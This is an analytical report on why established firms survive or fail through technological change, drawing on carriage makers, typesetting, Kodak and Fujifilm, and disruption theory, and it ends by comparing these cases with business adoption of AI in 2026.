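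It wasn't obvious beforehand that established firms would outlast start-ups. A carriage maker had money, buildings and customers, but it also had old habits and an old business to protect. Klepper compared the groups by estimating each firm's hazard, which is the risk that a firm still making cars would stop in a given year. In simplified form, his model of the hazard at age t is

h(t) = exp(a + bt)

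where a depends mainly on the firm's background and b on when it entered. A better background therefore lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every age, while the benefit of an early start grows as the firm gets older.

Klepper's estimate of *a* was about 0.39 lower for diversifying entrants from any industry than for firms with no relevant background, which multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.39), or 0.68. For entrants from the carriage, bicycle and engine industries, it was lower by a further 0.42, making their hazard 56 percent lower than that of firms with no relevant background. The yearly hazards can be used to estimate the share of firms that would still have been making cars after ten years.

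| Entered car making | No relevant background | New firm whose founder had headed a carriage, bicycle or engine firm | Existing carriage, bicycle or engine firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1895–1904 | 20% | 46% | 49% |
| 1905–1909 | 9% | 32% | 35% |
| 1910 or later | 6% | 27% | 30% |

Related experience helped a great deal, but in every period more than half of the firms that had it stopped making cars within ten years, as did about two-thirds of those that entered after 1904. The last two columns are nearly the same, so a carriage firm did hardly better than a new company run by the former head of a carriage firm. Klepper concluded that the useful abilities lay as much in people as in organisations.

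These figures cover only carriage makers that chose to make cars. Those firms probably had more money and better managers than the ones that stayed out, so a typical village wagon shop would have done worse.

In *The capabilities of new firms and the evolution of the US automobile industry* (2002), Klepper found that firms diversifying into cars outlasted new firms on average, but that spin-offs, the new firms founded by people from the leading car makers, lasted longest and came to dominate the industry. Making cars on a large scale raised new problems of organisation, which people learned to solve at companies such as Olds and Ford. In television, by contrast, established radio makers entered and kept the lead.

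Entering early also helped firms survive in the long run. Young firms failed at similar rates regardless of when they entered, but among firms that reached the age of fifteen, those that had entered before 1905 had a failure rate 76 percent lower than those that entered after 1909. Klepper argues that early entrants had already grown large and could spread the cost of a better production method over more cars. This lowered their costs, which let them grow further. Newcomers could hardly compete, and only fifteen more firms entered after 1922.

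### Other ways out of the carriage trade

Studebaker was the most successful carriage maker to take up cars, largely because it bought a car company. It began by selling cars made by E-M-F, a Detroit firm that former Ford and Cadillac employees had helped found, and later acquired the firm. As a big wagon maker, Studebaker had the money and reputation to do this, but most carriage makers had neither. It built its last car in 1966, and the corporation continued in other industries for some years.

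Kinney thought parts makers had made the most successful transition. His best example is Timken, whose roller bearings went into wagon wheels in the 1890s and which is still in business. A bearing reduces friction in a car wheel in much the same way, so Timken could keep its product and skills while its customers changed. A parts maker also did not have to guess which of 272 car producers would survive, as long as it sold to enough of them.

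Carriage makers already employed carpenters, painters and upholsterers, so building car bodies was the most natural step for them. Brewster, which had made carriages for the Vanderbilts and the Astors, began making car bodies in 1907, and Rolls-Royce bought it in 1925, according to Time's *Brewster on Ford*. The most important body maker, Fisher Body, was a new firm. Fred Fisher had learned the trade in his family's carriage shop in Ohio and worked for a Detroit carriage maker before he and his brother Charles founded the company in 1908. General Motors bought a majority stake in 1919 and the rest in 1926.

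William Durant ran the Durant-Dort Carriage Company of Flint, Michigan, which Cabral and colleagues describe as the largest maker of horse-drawn vehicles in the country. He had complained that cars were smelly, noisy and dangerous, but in 1904 he took charge of Buick, a struggling car company, and in 1908 he made it the foundation of General Motors. His partner, Dallas Dort, stayed with the carriage business, began making cars in 1915 and gave up in 1924. According to Techdirt, Durant left because his old company could not adapt. The partners' different fates also fit Klepper's finding about early entry, although two cases are weak evidence.

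Nobody knows how many of the 13,000 took each of these routes, or how many simply closed. The firms that left good records are mostly the ones that lasted.

### Cockshoot of Manchester

One such firm was Joseph Cockshoot and Co., a Manchester coachbuilder whose papers are held at the city's Museum of Science and Industry. *Adapting to the emergence of the automobile* uses them to trace the company's history from its first dealings with cars to the Second World War.

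Cockshoot had built carriages since 1844 for the wealthy families of Lancashire and Cheshire. By 1902 the directors had noticed that their customers were buying cars as well as carriages. In a letter to shareholders on 23 December 1902, they argued that customers would need new carriages less often, because a carriage would last much longer if its owner also used a car. They did not yet expect the car to replace the carriage. They had already visited coachbuilders in London, Paris and elsewhere to see how others were responding.

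The six directors voted four to two to open a motor department, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. The opponents were John Ainsworth, a large shareholder, and Ezra Miller, who made harness. Painters and carpenters could work on car bodies, but cars didn't need harness, and roughly a third of the workforce had skills that the change might make worthless. John Norris, who worked for the company at the time and later became a director, recalled that the disagreement lasted for years. By 1924 the company was describing the move in its catalogue as "but a natural development".

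The first year seemed to prove the opponents right. Nobody at Cockshoot knew how to repair an engine, so the company hired Fred Settle, a mechanic from one of Manchester's first garages. It also bought a local dealer's business to get his agencies, the rights to sell a manufacturer's cars in a particular area. Britain had about two hundred car makers, and it was hard to tell which were good. Cockshoot took on the Velox, the Rex, the Northern Runabout and the Stanley Steam Car, and did badly with all four. The motor department's loss in 1903 might well have closed a new garage with the same agencies, but Cockshoot covered it with profits from carriages.

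Cockshoot did better with Renault, where its former motor manager had gone to work. Of the 118 car bodies Cockshoot built in 1907, 78 were for Renaults. Many of Cockshoot's car buyers had been carriage customers. The Rice family, for example, had bought carriages or had them repainted in the 1890s and ordered car bodies in 1906 and 1908. Cockshoot's list of rich and loyal clients attracted manufacturers looking for buyers. The list was a complementary asset, which is something a firm needs, besides a technology itself, to profit from that technology.

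The company then left the carriage trade altogether. The history gives two dates, 1907 and October 1909, when Cockshoot put its remaining harness and whips up for auction. By either date, it had run the two businesses side by side for at least four years.

Horse-drawn transport in England and Wales was still growing in the 1900s, from 347,655 workers in 1901 to 374,587 in 1911. The number of chauffeurs and other motor drivers rose from 623 to 43,094 in the same period, but that was still only about a tenth of all road transport workers. The number of cabmen and their stable staff fell by a third, partly because of electric trams, while the number of people hauling goods by horse increased. Even the rich did not give up their horses at once. By 1911 there were 23,151 chauffeurs, but only 8,127 fewer coachmen and grooms than in 1901.

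Cockshoot moved to cars early because its customers did. Farm cart builders had no such warning and probably noticed little change until well after 1910, since motor lorries sold slowly before the First World War. Local trade directories list about as many coachbuilders in 1931 as in 1901, because many had switched to building motor bodies, but the number of wheelwrights fell sharply. These counts don't track individual businesses, so some of those listed in 1931 may have been new.

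The business of building car bodies did not last either. Cockshoot made 717 bodies before the First World War, 242 in the 1920s and only 68 in the 1930s, as car manufacturers began to press whole bodies from steel. Brian Norris, of the family that ran the company, said they had kept the workshop open in the 1930s "to keep the old men happy". By then Cockshoot made its money by selling cars. It had agreed to take fifty from Morris in 1919, and by 1925 it was taking 2,200 a year.

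Cockshoot stayed in business until Lex Garages bought it in 1968. It survived by changing its trade twice, first from carriages to car bodies and then to selling and servicing cars, and it never manufactured a car of its own.

### The buggy-whip argument

The best-known version of the carriage story is about buggy whips and comes from Levitt (1960), who argued in *Marketing Myopia* that industries decline because managers define their business by their product instead of by what customers need. His main example was the railways, which he thought lost passengers and freight because they saw themselves as being in the railway business rather than the transportation business. He called the buggy-whip industry "the classic example" of the same mistake. Whip makers might have survived, he wrote, if they had seen themselves as being in transportation. If they had seen themselves even just as providing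 a stimulant to an energy source, they might have gone on to make fan belts or air cleaners.

Levitt gave the whip makers one paragraph, with no evidence and no company names. By 1975, the Harvard Business Review had sold more than 265,000 reprints of the article. In a commentary added that year, Levitt said he had intended it as a manifesto rather than analysis.

Stross thought that people would hardly talk about buggy whips today without Levitt. *Whipping boy?* (2010), a post on the language blog Throw Grammar from the Train, responded with earlier examples. A 1941 manual for foremen used the whip industry as a warning, and in 1958 Life magazine told its readers not to invest in a whip factory just as a car industry was being born. In 1959 another business writer, Eugene Von Fange, made almost exactly Levitt's argument. Levitt gave the existing cliché a theory and made it respectable.

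For a firm deciding what to do, the important question is why some carriage firms survived, and commentators disagree about the answer. Stross argued that the whip makers never had a real chance. He cited Kinney, who said that carriage firms survived by having technical skills that were useful for cars, not by thinking of themselves as being in "personal transportation". Techdirt replied that Kinney's own example, Timken, proved Levitt right. It argued that Timken did well because it had not tied itself to one final product, and that the whip makers failed because they had. But Techdirt conceded that whether the whip makers could have adapted "remains an open question".

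Timken's success fits both accounts, but Klepper's figures help to decide between them. The 352 firms with no relevant background did worst as a group, even though all of them had defined themselves as car companies from the first day. Firms from the carriage, bicycle and engine industries lasted longer, despite having an older product to distract them. This is strong evidence that skill mattered more than a broad view of one's business, at least in car making. It also counts against Techdirt's claim that most carriage makers were held back by their old business, although that could still be true of those that never tried to make cars.

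Whip makers had little that a car company needed. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, made this point in *“Marketing Myopia” Myopia* (2018), in response to another writer's suggestion that they could have made self-starters. Whips and self-starters shared no materials, technology, production process or sales channel. He saw no better reason for whip makers to choose fan belts, and suggested that they might as well have defined their business as flagellation. A whip maker with savings could have bought a fan-belt factory, as could anyone else with the same money.

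Levitt has a point about attention. Cockshoot's directors acted in 1902 because they were watching what their customers bought, which is close to what he recommended. They then went into trades where their craftsmen, premises and customer contacts were useful. Ainsworth and Miller voted no even though they could see the same customers buying the same cars, so seeing the change did not settle how to respond to it.

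### What waiting cost a carriage maker

Whether a carriage maker could safely wait depended on what it planned to become. If it wanted to make cars, waiting was dangerous. Even among well-prepared firms that entered after 1909, fewer than a third would still have been making cars ten years later, and the survivors had to compete with companies that had started much earlier.

Firms in the other trades had more time. Brewster began making car bodies in 1907, and Fisher started in 1908. Anne Cowburn, a Manchester rival of Cockshoot's with similar customers, opened its garage in 1909, when it found that customers wanted to replace their carriages with cars. It may have lost some of them to Cockshoot by then, but it avoided buying into the agencies that failed in 1903. Cockshoot did not sign its most important contract, with Morris, until 1919.

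Some owners had good reason not to change. American carriage output stayed near its 1899 level until at least 1909. A wagon maker who was 50 when the first American cars went on sale could have run a profitable shop for most of his remaining career, then sold his tools and retired. He might have made more money that way than by putting his savings into a car company that failed.

Even if all 13,000 carriage businesses had switched to making cars in time, nearly all of them would still have had to find another business, because by 1941 nine companies made all of America's cars.

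## Why established firms fail or survive when technology changes

Carriage makers lasted longer in the car business when they had skills that a car company could use. Researchers studying other industries agree that skills matter but have also found other reasons for failure. A new design can confuse a firm that knows every part of the old one. Serving good customers can lead a firm to neglect a low-priced rival. Some firms own nothing besides their technology that a newcomer would need. These explanations overlap, but they differ on how much it helps an incumbent to see the change coming.

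### Lost skills and rearranged parts

In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published a study of American cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers from the start of each industry to 1980. They distinguished two kinds of technical change. A *competence-enhancing change* builds on what firms already know. Airlines that bought jets could still use their routes, ground staff and most of what their pilots knew. A *competence-destroying change* makes a firm's existing skills of little use. The rotary kiln, which bakes cement in a long turning cylinder, did this in the 1890s to firms that had mastered the old upright kilns. Tushman and Anderson found that new firms tended to introduce the competence-destroying changes and established firms the competence-enhancing ones.

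If they are right, an early warning may not help much, because a firm can see a competence-destroying change years ahead and still have little to offer when it arrives. A lot depends on how accessible the new skills are, as well as on how far the old ones become obsolete, according to *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two upheavals in the search for cancer drugs. Cockshoot, the Manchester coachbuilder, could hire a mechanic, but new skills are harder to get for a firm that needs a whole laboratory of scarce specialists.

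Some leading firms have failed even when the technology had hardly changed. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark proposed that the cause was *architectural change*, which alters how a product's parts fit together but leaves the parts much as they were. Their example was a company that makes large ceiling fans. It knows all about motors and blades, but in a small portable fan the motor, blades and housing affect one another differently. If the company's motor and blade departments have learned to discuss only what matters in a ceiling fan, nobody may notice the difference.

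The evidence came from the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips. Between 1962 and 1986 the industry went through five generations of machine, each with a different leading maker. In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for machines that pressed the pattern against the silicon. It then offered a model that could also leave a tiny gap between the pattern and the silicon, which caused less damage. Customers rarely used the gap because it wasn't accurate enough, and Kasper blamed their complaints on mistakes in the customers' own factories. When Canon brought out a machine designed around the gap, Kasper's engineers examined it and decided it was a copy of Kasper's. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

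Kasper's engineers had the new product in front of them and still misread it, so foresight alone would not have saved the firm. Spending more might not have saved it either. Established firms in the same industry invested heavily in new technologies but got less from the money than newcomers did, according to a later study by Henderson, summarised in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Other Disruption* (2016), considers architectural change more dangerous than the kind Christensen describes, though he found that some incumbents had survived it several times. He recommends, among other things, an integrated organisation, in which the people who design different parts work closely together.

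### Good customers and cheap rivals

Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, blamed sensible management for the failure of established firms. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), he asked why the leading makers of computer disk drives found it so hard to repeat their success when the technology and the market changed. He developed his answer into the theory of *disruptive innovation*, in which a firm keeps improving its product for its best customers until the product is better than many buyers need. A newcomer then offers a cheaper, worse product to buyers the firm doesn't much want, and improves it until the firm's main customers find it good enough too.

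Christensen often used steel as an example. In the 1970s, American minimills, small plants that melt scrap, could make only reinforcing bars for concrete. By his figures, the big steel companies earned a margin of about 7 percent on these bars and at least 25 percent on sheet steel, so they were glad to leave the bars to the minimills and invest in sheet. The minimills then learned to make the next cheapest product, and the big companies gave that up too, raising their average margin each time they dropped a product.

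In Christensen's view, an incumbent of this kind could respond, but its managers see no reason to. Foresight therefore helps more here than in the other cases, provided the firm gives the new business to a separate unit that can survive on small orders and low margins. He did not advise firms to convert their whole business. In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complained that many people misunderstood the theory, and warned incumbents against overreacting by dismantling a business that was still profitable.

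### What a firm owns besides the technology

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often lose to imitators. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which sold the first CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. But American hospitals needed training and quick repairs. General Electric provided these well, and EMI had little experience with them. EMI left the business about eight years after launching the scanner. General Electric's sales and service network was a complementary asset, as Cockshoot's list of rich clients had been.

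An incumbent with such an asset can be late to a new technology, or make a worse product, and still do well. If it sees a change coming, it should ask whether customers will still need what it owns. If they will, it has time to copy the new technology, license it or buy a firm that has it. When the new technology also replaces the factories, distribution and sales channels, Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) advise incumbents to cooperate with one another against the newcomers.

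### Typesetting from 1886 to 1990

In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (1997), Mary Tripsas compared these explanations by following the makers of typesetting machines, which printers used to compose text, for more than a century. The industry changed its technology three times, and in *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) she traced each change to a shift in what customers wanted.

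| Technology | First sold | How the machine formed letters | Some of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot metal | 1886 | Cast them from molten metal | Mergenthaler Linotype, Monotype, Intertype |
| Analog phototypesetting | About 1950 | Shone light through an image of each letter onto film | Intertype, Mergenthaler; newcomers Photon and Compugraphic |
| CRT phototypesetting | Mid-1960s | Drew them on a cathode-ray tube, as in an old television | Mergenthaler; newcomer Hell, of Germany |
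| Laser imagesetting | 1976 | Wrote the page in tiny dots with a laser | Monotype, Mergenthaler, Compugraphic |

The change from hot-metal typesetting to film was extremely competence-destroying, because the old companies were expert in precision metalwork and the new machines called for optics and electronics, and later software. The incumbents spent money on research, but their machines were often worse than the newcomers'. Intertype's first phototypesetter, the Fotosetter, was essentially a hot-metal machine with small film negatives in place of the moulds. Photon's founders, who had no hot-metal machine to start from, put the letters on a spinning disc and fired a flash lamp through it.

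Newcomers took a large part of the market for phototypesetters, and one of them, Compugraphic, became the biggest maker in the 1970s. Intertype had merged with Harris, a maker of printing presses, in 1957. Some newcomers also lost their independence. Photon sold itself to the label maker Dymo in the mid-1970s, and the Belgian film company Agfa bought Compugraphic in the 1980s. Mergenthaler also changed owners more than once, but it remained a leading maker of typesetting machines from the first technology to the last.

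Tripsas attributed the incumbents' survival largely to their typefaces. A newspaper that changed its typeface would look like a different newspaper, and advertising agencies asked for particular faces by name. Mergenthaler and Monotype had spent decades building their libraries. According to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *Typographer's View of Phototypesetting*, they at first supplied designs that were already popular as hand-set type, then found that they needed original ones to compete. Each maker's fonts worked only on its own machines, so a printer who needed Mergenthaler's faces had a good reason to buy a Mergenthaler machine even if a rival's was faster. Newcomers could copy the shapes of letters, which American law did not protect, but they couldn't use trademarked names such as Helvetica, and drawing a whole library took years.

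The font designs lasted far longer than any of the machines. Tripsas told the UCSB College of Engineering that she chose the subject after learning that a start-up founded by people from Xerox's research centre had licensed fonts from Mergenthaler, some from the 1800s.

PostScript, a computer language for describing pages that Adobe launched in the 1980s, weakened this protection. Typotheque's *New Faces* describes it as the first software that let people design and distribute fonts independently of whoever made the printing system. Eye (1992) observed that a machine branded "Linotype" would now set a typeface that anyone had drawn. Firms could no longer use their old font libraries to sell machines, because a complementary asset protects an incumbent's product only while customers can't get the asset separately. The libraries were still valuable, and a successor to Monotype now makes its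 money by selling fonts, including Linotype's.

### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, and the company spent billions of dollars on digital imaging over the following decades. King (2017) reports in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* that Christensen worked with Kodak on its plan and praised how the company carried it out. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of the market. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012, and people often say, wrongly, that it went bankrupt because it ignored digital photography.

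Digital cameras were a poor replacement for film as a business, because film customers kept buying film, processing and prints, whereas someone who bought a digital camera might buy nothing else for years. A Harvard Business School case study reports that in 2001 Kodak lost about $60 on every digital camera it sold. Phones later took over most of the market for cheap cameras. According to King's summary, Willy Shih, a former Kodak executive, came to think that the company had made several serious errors. It had enormous technical advantages in making film but none in sensors or electronics, and it hadn't thought hard enough about what winning the digital market would be worth. Even if it had won, its legacy obligations meant it could not have survived as a small digital company.

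Fujifilm faced the same collapse. By its own account, world demand for colour film peaked in 2000 and fell by more than 90 percent over the next ten years. It sold digital cameras too, but it cut thousands of jobs in photography and looked for other uses for its chemistry. It knew how to lay very thin, even coatings on plastic film, which makers of flat screens needed. It also developed a line of skin creams from its research on collagen, an ingredient of film, and on how to stop photographs from fading. Fujifilm's chief executive said that Kodak had "aimed to be a digital company, but that is a small business". King put Fujifilm's 2017 sales at $21 billion, of which digital cameras brought in about 5 percent.

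Fujifilm survived partly because of its chemistry and partly because it already had other businesses to fall back on. Nearly half of its sales in those years came from copiers, printers and related services, mostly through Fuji Xerox, a joint venture that dated from 1962 and that Fujifilm had controlled since 2001. Kodak, by contrast, spun off Eastman Chemical and sold its drug business in 1994 to concentrate on imaging. Eastman Chemical is still a large company, and if Kodak had kept it, Kodak might have looked much more like Fujifilm.

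Even Kodak survived, in this report's terms. It came out of bankruptcy in 2013 as a far smaller company with a different business, selling printing equipment and materials, though its old shareholders lost everything.

The advice to "become what is replacing you" assumes that the replacement is a good business and that the incumbent has some advantage in it. Kodak tried to do roughly this, and did it well for some years, but neither assumption held in its case. Sony had a similar experience when flat screens replaced television tubes. It lost money on flat screens for years, and one specialist thought it should have prepared to leave the business. Disney did better when computer animation replaced hand drawing. It worked with the newcomer, Pixar, and eventually bought it, while Disney's own strengths remained marketing, distribution and theme parks.

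### Testing disruption theory

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King, a management professor, and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on his own examples. They took the 77 cases of disruption in his first two books, the second written with Michael Raynor, and consulted about 80 experts who each knew at least one of the cases. Most were academics, and the rest were writers of industry histories, financial analysts and people who had worked in the industries. To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end. When experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers counted the answer that favoured the theory.

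| What the theory requires | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Established firms were improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 (61%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The experts said local butchers had not been improving before the big meatpackers arrived and had used the same tools for decades. Asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed before keyhole methods spread, a doctor replied by asking if that would mean "too little risk of death?" They also said post offices could hardly have competed with email, since their managers had little control over pay or prices.

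The 9 percent figure makes the theory look worse than it probably is. Only 17 cases met the requirement about customers' needs, so no more than 17 could have met all four. In his blog post *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), Gans remarked that the researchers had read the theory very literally. Christensen also allowed for newcomers that start by selling to people who had not bought such a product before, and in those cases it arguably matters less whether the old product exceeded customers' needs. But even without that requirement, the other claims would not fit many of the cases. In 30 cases the experts did not think the incumbents were able to respond, and in 29 the incumbents did not flounder.

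"Floundering" here meant losing a substantial share of the market, which a firm can do and still stay open for decades. So even the 48 cases don't show that 62 percent of incumbents closed.

King and Baatartogtokh offered other explanations. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity had attracted many start-ups, so incumbents could lose without making a mistake. Suppose five incumbents and 95 start-ups, equally capable, enter a new market that one firm comes to dominate. The winner will be a start-up 95 times out of 100, and afterwards people will ask what the incumbents did wrong. In at least 40 percent of the cases, changed conditions had made large-scale operation cheaper, which left room for fewer firms. Other companies still had to pay costs from an earlier time. Bethlehem Steel, for example, owed pensions and health care to a growing number of retirees while its workforce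 shrank. When a journalist asked Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whether he could have saved the company, he suggested that nobody could have.

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory of disruption in the New Yorker in June 2014, and Slate (2014) went through her main points. Christensen described the disk-drive maker Seagate as a victim of disruption, but it was the largest company in its industry in 1997, when his first book appeared. U.S. Steel, another supposed victim, was still a leading steelmaker, and Lepore blamed its troubles on strikes rather than minimills. The Disruptive Growth Fund, which used the theory to help choose shares, opened in 2000 and closed within a year, after losing 64 percent of its value while the Nasdaq index lost 50 percent.

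Lepore's criticism made Christensen furious. In Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, he answers that U.S. Steel still made sheet steel at the top of the market but had "been driven out everywhere else", and that disruption is "a process, not an event". Raynor's reply, Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, describes the theory as a work in progress and places Lepore in a movement that wanted to discredit it rather than correct it.

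Lepore and Christensen both had a point about steel. U.S. Steel had survived, as Lepore argued, and it remained independent until Nippon Steel bought it in 2025, but it had also lost several markets, which is what Christensen was counting. The fund is weak evidence because a single year in the middle of a crash could sink almost any set of technology shares.

The theory's record of predictions is a more serious problem. Danneels (2004) had already listed its predictive use and the success of some incumbents among the questions that needed more research. In 1995 Christensen and a colleague expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace firms that stayed with the 2.5-inch size, but the smaller drives disappeared. In 2003 he and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray imaging improved so quickly that ultrasound remained a specialist tool. In 2007 he doubted that the iPhone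 would succeed, and later explained that it had disrupted personal computers rather than phones. A theory that its author can reinterpret like this after the event is hard to use for prediction. King and Baatartogtokh recommended treating it as a warning about a mistake that managers sometimes make, which seems about right.

### The firms that nobody writes about

Christensen chose his 77 cases because they seemed to illustrate his theory, so they can't show how often incumbents fail. Nearly every collection of business stories has the same problem. Writers look for famous collapses and recoveries, and leave out firms that carried on much as before or were ruined by changing too soon. Statisticians call this *selection bias*, meaning that the way someone picked the cases has shaped the result.

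Case studies chosen by their outcomes can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new technology reaches an industry with 100 firms. Fifty rebuild themselves around it at once and 50 wait, and ten fail in each group, so rebuilding makes no difference to survival. If a book then covers only the ten firms that waited and failed and the ten most successful firms that rebuilt, readers will wrongly conclude that rebuilding helped firms survive, even though every story in the book is true.

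Some firms have moved to a new technology too soon. Addressograph-Multigraph, a long-established American maker of addressing and duplicating machines, hired a new chief executive in 1976 to turn it into a high-technology office company. He bought small electronics firms, moved the headquarters to Los Angeles and changed the name to AM International. The company lost $245 million in its 1981 financial year and filed for bankruptcy in 1982. In 1983 the newspaper group Knight-Ridder started Viewtron, which delivered news, shopping and banking to home screens. Knight-Ridder predicted remarkably well what people would do with the internet, but it was more than ten years too early, and it closed the service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. Both companies tried to become what they thought would replace them, but speakers who warn against delay seldom mention either.

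Firms that survived quietly are even harder to find, because not much happened to them. Dairy Queen was already selling ice cream when McDonald's and Burger King spread along the new American highways, and it is still in business, but its survival isn't dramatic enough to attract readers. One director of a research program on strategy told King and Baatartogtokh that "on average, managers make the right choices." He said firms with the right capabilities usually adopted a new technology, while weaker ones made what money they could from the old market as it declined.

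To avoid the bias, a researcher has to list the firms before knowing what became of them, or at least include both failures and successes. Klepper did this for car makers, and Tripsas followed a whole industry rather than its best-known failure.

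## Where the historical cases fit AI and where they do not

The carriage makers' failure is a fair warning to a hospital or a builder only if its cause is also present in health care or building. Carroll and Sørensen (2024), in *Strategy Theory Using Analogy*, show how easily such comparisons go wrong. Suppose someone had predicted that Facebook would succeed because Intel had, since both were huge, dominated their markets and spent heavily on computing. By most accounts, Intel succeeded because chip factories cost so much that the biggest producer had the lowest cost per chip, and because customers who had built on its designs could not easily leave. Facebook started in a dorm room and had no such factories, so Intel's history gave no reason to expect Facebook to succeed, even though it did.

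They advise starting with the old outcome, working out what caused it, and looking for those causes in the new case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, the philosopher Mary Hesse set a similar standard in 1966. She required the shared features to be causally connected with the outcome and allowed no essential difference between the cases. The entry describes her causal requirement as too strict. For example, Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, based only on a dozen properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. But Franklin then proposed an experiment to test his prediction, and a firm can't safely test a prediction about its own survival.

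Managers also have to decide which features matter when they compare industries. *Strategy making in novel and complex worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes them as choosing, from a long list, the few features they believe separate similar industries from different ones. If a manager chooses only the arrival of a new technology, every industry facing one will seem similar to the carriage trade.

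Carriage buyers switched to a different product that few carriage firms could make profitably, whereas factories that electrified kept selling the same goods.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Cars | Digital photography | Electricity | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it replaces | The carriage maker's product | Film and prints | A factory's source of power | An input at most firms, the product at some |
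| How an existing firm gets it | Learns to make cars, or sells other firms' | Develops electronics or buys them in | Buys power once the lines arrive | Subscribes, often the same day |
| Existing skills | Harness making lost its value, coach painting did not | Film chemistry lost its main use | Weaving kept its value | Routine drafting and checking lose value first |
| Pace | Carriage output fell by over 90% from 1909 to 1929 | Film demand fell by over 90% from 2000 to 2010 | Electric share of factory drive rose from under 5% to 78% from 1899 to 1929 | Better models every few months |
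| Who controls it | 272 American car makers in 1909, 9 in 1941 | Camera makers, later phone makers | Utilities, or the factory's own generator | A few laboratories, plus open models that firms can run themselves |

Which historical case fits a firm depends mostly on whether AI replaces the firm's product or helps make it. The carriage case fits a firm whose product AI itself can supply. An agency that sells routine translations can buy excellent AI tools and still lose its customers, because they can use the same tools themselves. The electricity case fits a firm that uses AI to make something else, such as a repaired boiler or a night in a hotel. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that most of the gains from electricity came in the industries that used it, and expects that AI could follow the same path. Kodak's history is a further warning for the translation agency,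 because the technology that replaces a product may be a poor business for the old producer to enter.

Access to AI is much closer to access to electricity than to carmaking. A carriage maker couldn't rent the ability to make cars. A factory could buy electricity, but it often had to wait for power lines and suitable machines. A firm that subscribes to an AI service in 2027 will probably get better tools than one that subscribed in 2024. This makes it easier to start late, although new rivals can subscribe just as easily.

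AI's effect on a firm's skills depends on what work its people do. Enveda, an American drug developer, works with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic Moves into AI Drug Development in Force*, a Chinese news article by Long Yue, reports that Enveda's manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75 percent of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven they had missed. Human review time fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. The chemists still need their chemistry, so AI reduced the value of only one part of their job, much as Cockshoot still needed its painters after it no longer needed harness makers. The same change would destroy the main competence of a company that sold only document review.

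None of the older technologies spread or improved as fast as AI. American carriage makers had about fourteen years from the first car sales before their own output fell. A firm whose product AI can supply may have much less time.

Lack of control seems to be the biggest risk of relying on an AI subscription. In June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that a legal software firm with Canadian developers sued the government over the shutdown. Factories that worried about their power supply could keep a generator, and a firm today can similarly keep an open model on its own computers or a contract with a second laboratory. So the electricity case still fits, and the sensible precaution involves much less than becoming an AI company.

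### A publisher that fits both cases

Many firms are mixed cases. A bank can use AI to draft loan files, much as a mill used motors to drive looms, but it could lose profitable deposits if customers had an assistant that moved their savings to whichever account paid the best rate.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, tax software and news, is further along. A lawyer who can ask a chatbot about a point of law may need a legal database less, so part of its product faces the carriage maker's problem. But the company also has a large collection of legal material that its editors have written and organised. Court decisions are public, but the editors' notes are not, and customers may want the notes whichever AI they use. The notes could protect Thomson Reuters as typefaces protected Mergenthaler.

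In August 2026 Thomson Reuters launched its own language model, Thomson, which it describes as "fully owned and controlled" by the company (Thomson Reuters, 2026). According to Blake (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Launches $40M LLM Built on Qwen*, the company invested $40 million and started from Qwen, a model by the Chinese firm Alibaba, while also expanding its use of Claude. Products with generative AI made up 32 percent of the yearly value of its contracts by the second quarter. At its rival LexisNexis, AI products account for 90 percent of new sales, according to Karpmyr (2026), in *Lexisnexis*.

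Both figures probably include older databases with an assistant added, so they don't measure what customers pay for the AI itself. They suggest that an established publisher can become an AI product maker while it still owns something that customers need. Thomson Reuters could do so without inventing a model from scratch, but at a price that a small legal publisher can't afford.

### Many occupations at once

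Most industries came to use electricity, but only for a few kinds of work, mainly driving machines, lighting and heating. AI can affect a firm's lawyers, accountants, programmers and marketing staff in the same year. Zeytoon-Nejad argues that AI could influence virtually every sector because all sectors involve analysis and decisions.

AI's breadth strengthens the slogan's first premise, that AI changes the cost or quality of most work. It also makes it harder to escape by changing businesses. Fujifilm could move into flat screens and skin creams, which digital cameras did not threaten, but an accounting firm that loses its routine work and moves into legal advice will face the same AI there. Breadth does not support the second premise, though, since a builder that uses AI in six departments still spends most of its money on bricks, land and on-site workers.

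### Improvement within months

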